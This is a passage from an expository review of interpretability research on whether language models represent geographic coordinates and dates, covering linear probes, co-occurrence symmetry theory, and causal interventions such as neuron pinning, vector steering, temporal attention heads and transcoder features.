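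That conclusion needs a check, because a noisy map would also order things poorly at close range. Suppose a probe reads a perfectly continuous timeline, with a random error of the same typical size added for every person. If w is the share of the variance that lies within groups, the within-group correlation should then be about

r = √( w / (w + (1 − R²)/R²) )

With w = 0.004 for centuries and Llama's R² of 0.78, this formula gives 0.12, the measured value. With w = 0.04, it also gives the figures for latitude within countries.

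| What the probe reads | Centuries: measured | Centuries: noisy timeline | Countries: measured | Countries: noisy map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

For dates, a smooth but blurred timeline would produce the measured ordering. Llama's median error over all the historical figures is 95 years, so the probe could hardly put people who died in the same century in order. The low correlation within centuries therefore can't show whether the activations contain a timeline or a set of separate boxes. The sorting is also too imprecise to be called sorting into centuries. Knowing only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400 would be enough to reach an R² of 0.80.

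For places, every method falls short of the noisy map, because some of the score comes from recognizing the country without the position inside it. Llama, the better model, comes closer to the noisy map than Pythia or GloVe, so less of its score comes from recognizing the country alone.

Barenholtz then removed country and century from the activations. For each place, he subtracted the part of its vector that a linear formula could predict from its country, which leaves roughly the difference between that place and an average place in the same country. A new probe on what remained had an R² of 0.01 or less. The R² would be low even if the model had a perfect map, because only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, which limits the R² to about 0.04 after this operation.

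More tellingly, a new probe on the remaining activations orders places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the ordinary probe. Fitting the last 4% of the variance does little to improve an ordinary probe's overall fit. Once the countries are removed, only that 4% is left to fit, and the activations contain a fair amount of information about position within countries that the ordinary probe had not used.

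Static vectors also contain part of this finer position. When Barenholtz also removed the information that static vectors contain beyond country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 when he removed a random part of the same size. Most of the ordering within countries therefore survives. Among historical figures, the weak ordering within centuries fell from 0.13 to 0.03, so the transformer seems to add little to what static vectors already contain about it.

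### Leaving out continents and periods

Barenholtz also ran a harder held-out test, using layer 19, in which he left out one of five continents at a time and pooled the predictions for all five. Every method did worse than guessing the mean. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on a random split. GloVe had R² values of −0.52 and −0.89. With the Americas left out, Llama's median longitude error was 152 degrees.

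A model that held a real map might be expected to place an unseen continent. A linear probe can fail at this even when the map is perfect, however. Suppose a model stores longitude exactly, as a point on a circle with the coordinates cos(longitude) and sin(longitude). A researcher fits a linear probe to places spread evenly from 20 degrees west to 180 degrees east, which leaves out the Americas. The best linear formula is

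predicted longitude = 80 + 77 · sin(longitude − 80°)

The formula works tolerably for Africa, Europe and Asia, but it puts Mexico City, at 99 degrees west, at about 79 degrees east, the longitude of central India. It is off by nearly 180 degrees because a straight line fitted to the near side of the circle maps points on the far side back onto the near side. Always guessing the average of the other continents would also miss the Americas by about 140 degrees. An error of 152 degrees could therefore occur whether the model represents a perfect globe or has no information at all.

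The results for dates are easier to interpret. Barenholtz divided the death years into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out one at a time. All the methods do badly on the earliest and latest periods, which require the probe to extrapolate beyond its training data. For the period from 1600 to 1814, the probe has training data on both sides. Llama's median error there is 97 years, about the same as its 101 years on a random split, so the probe can place people from two centuries it wasn't trained on. The static word vectors GloVe and Word2Vec have median errors of 183 and 210 years, close to the error of a little over 200 years from always guessing 1490, near the middle of the dataset.

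### How word statistics produce circles, timelines and maps

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that word associations can produce a map's geometry by themselves, though most of the argument so far has treated associations as cruder than a map. They prove the result for static word embeddings and compare its predictions with a language model. The derivation has five steps.

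**Count how often words occur together.** Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j close together in a text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be how common each word is. The normalized co-occurrence is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

It is 0 for two unrelated words and about 0.67 for words that occur together twice as often as chance would suggest.

In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that training a Word2Vec-style model produces vectors whose inner products approximately match this table, so that wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ.

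If how often two dates occur together depends only on the time between them, "1910" and "1920" should occur together about as often as "1940" and "1950". Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry. They found that it describes months and years well in English Wikipedia, where M falls off roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

To find the principal components, we can use the fact that a table whose entries depend only on distance has waves as its eigenvectors, the patterns that the table only rescales. For example, a table M for the four seasons could have entries of 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.5 for neighboring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones.

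| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the table by the yearly wave (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), the same wave times 0.8. The shifted wave (0, 1, 0, −1) also returns multiplied by 0.8. The fastest wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), returns multiplied by only 0.2. The same thing happens for any number of points on a cycle, because for a wave with frequency k

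Σⱼ C(xⱼ − xᵢ) · cos(k·xⱼ) = [Σₐ C(a) · cos(k·a)] · cos(k·xᵢ)

C is the co-occurrence at a given distance, and a runs over the distances. The sine terms cancel because C is the same in both directions. After centering, the principal components of the word vectors are these waves, each scaled by the square root of its multiplier.

The slowest waves have the largest multipliers, so they dominate. In the example, the two leading components put the seasons at four points on a circle: spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Historical years don't wrap around, so their first component rises roughly from the earliest year to the latest and their second is an arch. Plotted together, the two form an open curve. For places, the leading components vary slowly across the map.

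A linear probe can recover a coordinate from such components because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best linear formula on the first r components falls at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. In their idealized setting, with many evenly spaced words, 12 components guarantee an R² of about 0.89 for a timeline but only 0.51 for a map, which needs about 100 components to reach 0.88. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly found that in Llama-2 a few components gave the rough order, while accurate values took many more.

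Word vectors can arrange the months in a circle even without data on how often the months occur together. Karkada and colleagues erased every co-occurrence between two months from the co-occurrence table for a 25,000-word vocabulary, and 1,000-dimensional vectors still formed the circle. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, and each month's associations with them are enough to restore its place in the year. Associations with number words, which are not seasonal, do not restore it. The same should hold for geography, because the use of words such as the British spellings and tropical disease names in Barenholtz's word list varies with location.

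In Gemma 2 2B, the vectors for American states show the slow variation across the map that the theory predicts, but one leading component tracks something the theory does not cover: whether a state's name has two tokens, as in "New York". The curve formed by the Wikipedia vectors for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks down.

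The theory does not predict at which layer any of this should appear in a transformer, but one result shows how context changes a vector across layers. Because "May" is also a common verb, its static vector lies off the circle of months. When the prompt is only the word "May", the vector stays off the circle through all of Gemma's layers. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades across the layers. The circle comes from word statistics, and the layers use context to resolve which sense of the word is meant. Karkada and colleagues say that their theory does not yet explain this step.

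### What each reading explains about the rise

The dispute combines two separate questions, whether the activations hold continuous positions or only groups, and whether these come from word associations or from something more. Karkada and colleagues' result means that the activations could hold continuous positions that come from word associations. A smooth map is therefore not evidence against Marcus, and success with static vectors is not evidence that a model has only a list of countries.

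On the associations reading, R² rises with depth mostly because the model identifies which place a name refers to and adds what it has stored about that place, through the lookup in the feed-forward steps. The numbers for Llama-2-7B fit this well. For latitude, R² is already 0.49 at layer 0, and averaging the pieces of the name brings it to 0.53. On the places that static article vectors cover, they reach 0.79 and Llama reaches 0.89. So roughly 0.26 of the rise could come from identifying the place and retrieving its associations, and about 0.10 goes beyond what the Wikipedia associations supply. For year of death, the article vectors account for almost all of Llama's R². The plateau would then begin once the model has retrieved the associations.

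The best evidence for a map is in that last 0.10. Llama's median error is less than a third of the article vectors' error, its activations order places within countries at 0.55 once the country is removed, and a probe on them can date people from a two-century gap in the probe's training data. The within-country ordering also improves with depth, from 0.10 at layer 0 to 0.35 at layer 24, so the layers add some finer position as well as better guesses at the country. However, Llama-2 learned from far more text than Wikipedia2Vec, which had one encyclopedia, and more text might sharpen associations too. Barenholtz's comparison can't separate the effects of more text, a different training objective and computation in context.

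The limitations he lists matter most for larger models. Llama-2-7B is the largest transformer he tested, and he says that bigger ones may do more than coarse sorting or generalize better to unseen continents. He left out the datasets for the United States and New York, where country membership can't help and a finer map would show most clearly. His baseline ignores word order, so it probably understates what associations can do.

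Barenholtz proposes tests in which the text contradicts the associations, for example by giving a place a location that its name and neighbors would not suggest. Suppose a story puts a town called Little Norway on the coast of Kenya. A probe should place the town in Scandinavia if it reads the name's associations, and in East Africa if it reads a position worked out from the story. Fitting the probe at every layer would also show the layer at which the description begins to outweigh the name.

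## Does the model use what the probe finds, and at which layers?

Ernie Davis doubted that models use the positions that probes find. Causal interventions can test this. Several researchers have intervened on places, dates and spatial relations, and their results give some indication of which layers matter.

### Writing, reading and using

The curve for latitude invites three questions and answers only the second.

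| Question | Experiment that answers it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which blocks write latitude into the residual stream? | Set the output of some attention or feed-forward steps to zero and measure how far probe scores at later layers fall | Other blocks may make up for the loss |
| At which layer is latitude easiest to read? | Fit a probe at every layer | The answer depends on the probe, the token and the label |
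| At which layers does latitude affect the answer? | Change the vector at one layer and measure the change in the model's answer | The change may damage more than latitude |

The answers can differ even in a model that always uses latitude. In the earlier example of two-part names, the attention step wrote all the information needed to compute the latitude, but a linear probe scored 0 until the feed-forward step had run.

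Near the output, a probe can also find information in a token's vector that the model no longer uses. In the prompt "Fenway Park is in the city of", a change to the vector at "Park" can affect the answer only if attention in a later block carries it to "of". Changing that vector after the last block therefore has no effect on the answer, though the probe's accuracy there can be as high as in earlier layers. Attention carries facts from a name to later tokens in the middle and upper layers, so the effect of changing the name's vector probably starts to fall well before the output.

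### Properties that a model carries without using

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a property has to be useful for a model's task before a probe can decode it. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which properties such as tense could not help with the task. Probes could still read those properties from the trained models, and much of the information came from the word embeddings the models started training with. Something similar could be true of geography, since Barenholtz's probes could read a good part of the latitude signal from the token embedding, whether or not any later block uses it.

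Elazar and colleagues, who found that removing a highly decodable property could do little harm, used a more direct test called amnesic probing. A researcher fits a linear classifier with weights w for the property, then subtracts from every vector h its component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The researcher trains a classifier to read the property from the model's vectors, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than guessing. The researcher then runs the rest of the model on the altered vectors and compares its predictions with the original ones. As a control, the researcher deletes the same number of random directions to measure how much damage any deletion would do.

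Nobody seems to have published this test for coordinates or dates at every layer, and a null result would be hard to interpret. If a researcher deleted latitude from the vector for "Park" at layer 10, blocks 11 to 16 might retrieve the latitude again, because the rest of the vector still identifies the stadium.

### Neurons that line up with the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that the model uses what the probe finds in single feed-forward neurons. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity with the probe's weights for one coordinate, which they could compare directly because each set of weights has the same number of entries. If the weights of Llama-2-7B's roughly 350,000 neurons were random, the best match would have a cosine of only about 0.07, so a high cosine is unlikely to be due to chance.

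Gurnee and Tegmark then projected the activations for each dataset onto the weights of the best-matching neurons, and the results tracked the true places and dates for every type of entity. For neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B (L19.3610), the correlation with the release dates of songs, films and books was 0.77. The neuron's weights come only from training on text, with no dates as labels, so they treat the performance of such neurons as a lower bound on how well the model represents time.

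To test whether L19.3610 affects the output, they gave the model a title and its creator followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would be the decade digit. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token and tried a range of values. Changing the value could change the model's prediction for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book). For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from the layer.

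In another experiment, they set one neuron at a time to zero and ran the model on Wikipedia articles about places and recent art. For each of four neurons, they listed the ten contexts in which the loss on the next token rose the most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so a rise of 2.1 means this probability fell to about an eighth of its original value.

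| Neuron | Contexts that suffered most | Largest rise in loss | Probability of the correct token divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 (space) | Climate descriptions, mostly codes such as "Aw" after "Köppen" | 2.11 | 8.2 |
| L20.7423 (space) | Phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", followed by "Europe" | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| L18.9387 (time) | Mostly titles of singles and albums from the early 1990s | 2.25 | 9.5 |
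| L19.3610 (time) | Mostly titles of songs and albums | 1.08 | 3.0 |

Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses features of space and time. The pinning experiment shows that one neuron aligned with the probe can change an answer about a date. But it covers only three works, and the neuron may raise the scores of certain digits without any later block using its output as a date.

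The zeroing experiment is weaker evidence. Any neuron has ten contexts where zeroing it hurts prediction most, and Gurnee and Tegmark list no such contexts for neurons unrelated to space or time. The evidence therefore depends on how well the contexts match the neuron's supposed meaning, and they match only partly. L20.7423 looks more like a neuron for Europe than one for a coordinate, which would fit a model that sorts places into regions as well as one with a map. In eight of the ten contexts for L19.3610, the model has to predict a word in a title or a name, and in only two does it have to predict a digit of a year.

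These neurons are in layers 18 to 20 of 32, shortly after the probe's curve levels off, which is where one would expect later blocks to start reading location and date. But a search that starts from a probe in the middle of the model will tend to find neurons nearby.

### Moving a city inside the model

In 2023, Chen and colleagues set out to supply the causal test that they thought was missing, using cities from the 100 countries with the most entries in a public list. Their curve for DeBERTa-v2 levels off at layer 12 of the 24 they plotted. That may not be halfway through the model, because the 1.5-billion-parameter version they name has 48 blocks and the 24-block version is smaller. In GPT-Neo, which has 24 blocks, the maps at layer 12 and the last layer looked much alike. Chen and colleagues also compared distances between countries in the activations with real distances. The average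 rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.21, and they describe this part of the evidence as not very robust.

They adjusted each city's vector step by step so that the probe placed the city closer to its true location, and also did the reverse. In the first test, a separate classifier trained on the last layer predicted each city's country. Its accuracy rose as the vectors moved toward the true locations and fell as they moved away, while random noise made no difference. When they pushed Tokyo toward Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer.

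This test shows that a change made in the middle layers survives to the end in a form a classifier can read, but not that the model uses location. The researchers moved each vector toward the true coordinates, which added information about the country that the later blocks only had to pass on.

The second test used GPT-Neo's own predictions, so it bears more directly on whether the model uses what the probe finds. Chen and colleagues changed the layer 12 vector at the last token of the city's name, then let the model complete "is located in the country of". They took 80 steps in each direction.

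| Measure | 80 steps toward the true location | 80 steps away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.18 percentage points | −50 points, to nearly zero |
| Correct country among the top five | +0.35 points | −70 points, to nearly zero |
| Score (logit) of the correct country | +0.012 | −9.25 |

The caption of their plot assigns the accuracy figures to conditions other than those given here, but only this reading fits their text. The small gains were statistically significant over 100 repetitions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could hardly help, whereas removing the information badly hurt performance.

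The arithmetic of the steps may also explain the imbalance. With a linear probe and a squared-error loss, each step multiplies the probe's error by a constant. If a step toward the true location multiplies it by 0.9, a step away multiplies it by 1.1. After 80 steps, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 0.002 degrees in the first case and grows to about 20,000 degrees in the second. That growth puts the vector far outside the range that the model's later blocks normally receive. Almost any push of that length might ruin the answer, and Chen and colleagues report no random push for this second test. The best evidence that GPT-Neo uses location is therefore the tiny gain of 0.18 points.

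### Attention heads that respond to the year

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, studied facts that change over time, with prompts such as "In 2009, the name of the president of South Korea was". They scored each connection between parts of the model by how much removing it lowered the log probability of the right answer, and kept the connections that mattered. In Llama-2-7B-chat, two attention heads, which they call temporal heads, appeared in almost every set of kept connections for facts that depend on a year and in none for facts that don't, such as the color of a fruit's inside. These heads, head 0 in block 15 and head 3 in block 18 (counting blocks from 0), attend strongly to the year and to the subject that follows it.

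Switching the heads off gave these results. The middle columns show the average probability of the correct answer, in percent. The last column shows how much the model's answers to general trivia questions overlap with the expected answers, measured by F1.

| Model | Heads switched off | Facts that depend on a year | Unchanging facts | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Blocks 15 and 18 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
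| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Block 17 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | Block 10 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The effects are specific to time but small. Llama-2 kept 86% of the probability it gave to the right answers when its temporal heads were switched off. The larger fall in Phi-3-mini came almost entirely from one of the seven categories, national defense budgets, where the probability dropped from 73.7% to 11.5%. In the other six, the average fall was 0.7 percentage points.

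Park and colleagues also copied the output of single heads from prompts the model answered correctly into a prompt it got wrong. In their main example, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. They tried every head in the model, and head 3 in block 18 succeeded most often.

These heads help the model choose among stored facts according to a year in the prompt. A probe for year of death instead reads a date that the model has to recall from a name such as "Cleopatra". The heads are evidence that Llama-2 uses years in its middle layers, but not that it uses the direction the probe finds.

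### Features inside the feed-forward steps

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes results like Gurnee and Tegmark's hard to interpret. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) therefore uses transcoders, wide networks that each imitate one feed-forward step while keeping only a few of their units, called features, active at a time. It traces which features influenced the answers to questions such as "In 2024, who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?"

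In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 blocks, 31 features responded to every year tested, concentrated in layers 4 to 7. One of them responded to years that start with 20. Other features, from layer 4 upward, responded to particular years. Three strong features at layer 14 each responded to a short stretch of years between 2015 and 2024, and to people, places and events from that time. A feature for the coronavirus pandemic appeared as early as layer 7.

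Govindan and colleagues then disrupted the 31 general time features and, separately, a set of control features. In Gemma, they added 1 to each activation, then multiplied by −2, so an activation of 5 became −12. This is harsher than switching a feature off, because feature activations are normally zero or positive, so the controls are essential. The table gives F1 on questions that name a year, averaged over 2020 to 2024.

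| Model | Unchanged | Time features disrupted | Control features disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Only Gemma gives a clean result. In Qwen, disrupting the control features did almost as much damage as disrupting the time features, and in Llama it did far more. Disrupting the time features also lowered Qwen's F1 on arithmetic problems from 0.52 to 0.31, but it did not hurt Gemma's or Llama's arithmetic.

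Even in Gemma, the disrupted model's F1 fell below its score for "Who recently won", so it often gave a different answer from the one it would give if it simply ignored the year. Disrupting strong features at layer 12 and above did less harm, with an average F1 of 0.54. In the opposite experiment, Govindan and colleagues amplified the features for one year in questions that did not mention it. F1 against the correct answers for that year rose from 0.06 to 0.16, compared with 0.32 when the question named the year.

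They also repeated Park and colleagues' search for temporal heads and found some in layers 0, 2 and 7 of Gemma, but none in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B. Park and colleagues had found candidates in blocks 18 and 23 of Llama-3-8B, although their method did not fully support that model. Temporal heads in the middle layers may therefore appear only in some models, or only with some combinations of model and method.

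### Readable and still hard to steer

Tehenan and colleagues could read spatial relations almost perfectly, but their control over the model's answers varied widely by relation. To test whether the model used the directions they had found, they added the direction for one relation to the vector at the final token, just before the model answered, and checked whether the model then named that relation. In 100 trials per relation, it did so every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind".

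They suspect that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't explain why steering fails for "behind", which is one word. The successes are also hard to interpret, because steering toward "left" just before the answer may raise the probability of the word "left" without changing how the model represents the objects' positions. A stricter test would steer the model toward "left" and then ask a question whose answer depends on the position but does not contain the word.

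Othello is a stronger case because the model outputs legal moves, not the name of the property. Nanda and colleagues added their probe's directions to the residual stream to change the model's representation of a square, and its predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

### Where to edit a fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing where a model recalls a fact gave no insight into which layer would be best to edit when replacing that fact with a new one. Researchers might expect such edits to work best at the layer where the fact is stored. Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a fact, for example, changes the weights of the middle feed-forward steps, to which they had traced recall. Hase, Bansal and colleagues also tested other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In one of these variants, tracing did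 relate to success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

The residual stream makes the mismatch between tracing and editing less surprising. An edit only has to add a strong enough new signal to the stream before later tokens read the name, and it can do that in a layer that contributed little to the original fact. So the mismatch does not show that tracing was wrong about where the model recalls the fact, but it does mean that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact is stored. The layer where a probe works best is also no more reliable than tracing as a guide to where an edit will work.

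### Do the layers match?

| Study | Model and number of blocks | Where a probe reads best | Where changes affect the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama-2-7B, 32 | Levels off around layer 16 | Neurons in layers 18 to 20 |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, 32 | Not probed | Heads in blocks 15 and 18 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 24 | Similar at layer 12 and the last layer | Layer 12, the only one tested on the next word |
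| An and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 | Layer 20 | Strongest at layers 14 to 18 |
| Govindan and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 26 | Not probed | Features in layers 4 to 7 and around 14 |

The results for Llama-2 agree best with one another. Park and colleagues also corrupted the prompt and traced which vectors restore the right answer. For the subject's tokens, these were mainly in layers 10 to 20, which include the last part of the rise in Gurnee and Tegmark's curve and the start of the plateau. The early features in Gemma don't necessarily contradict this, because recognizing a year in the prompt takes less computation than recalling one.

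Only An and colleagues measured both curves on the same labels in the same model, and their probe scores have the inconsistencies described earlier. The other rows combine results from different tasks, and several teams looked for effects only where they already expected them. None of the rows shows that a model uses recalled coordinates or dates in the last third of its layers, although probes for both still score well there.
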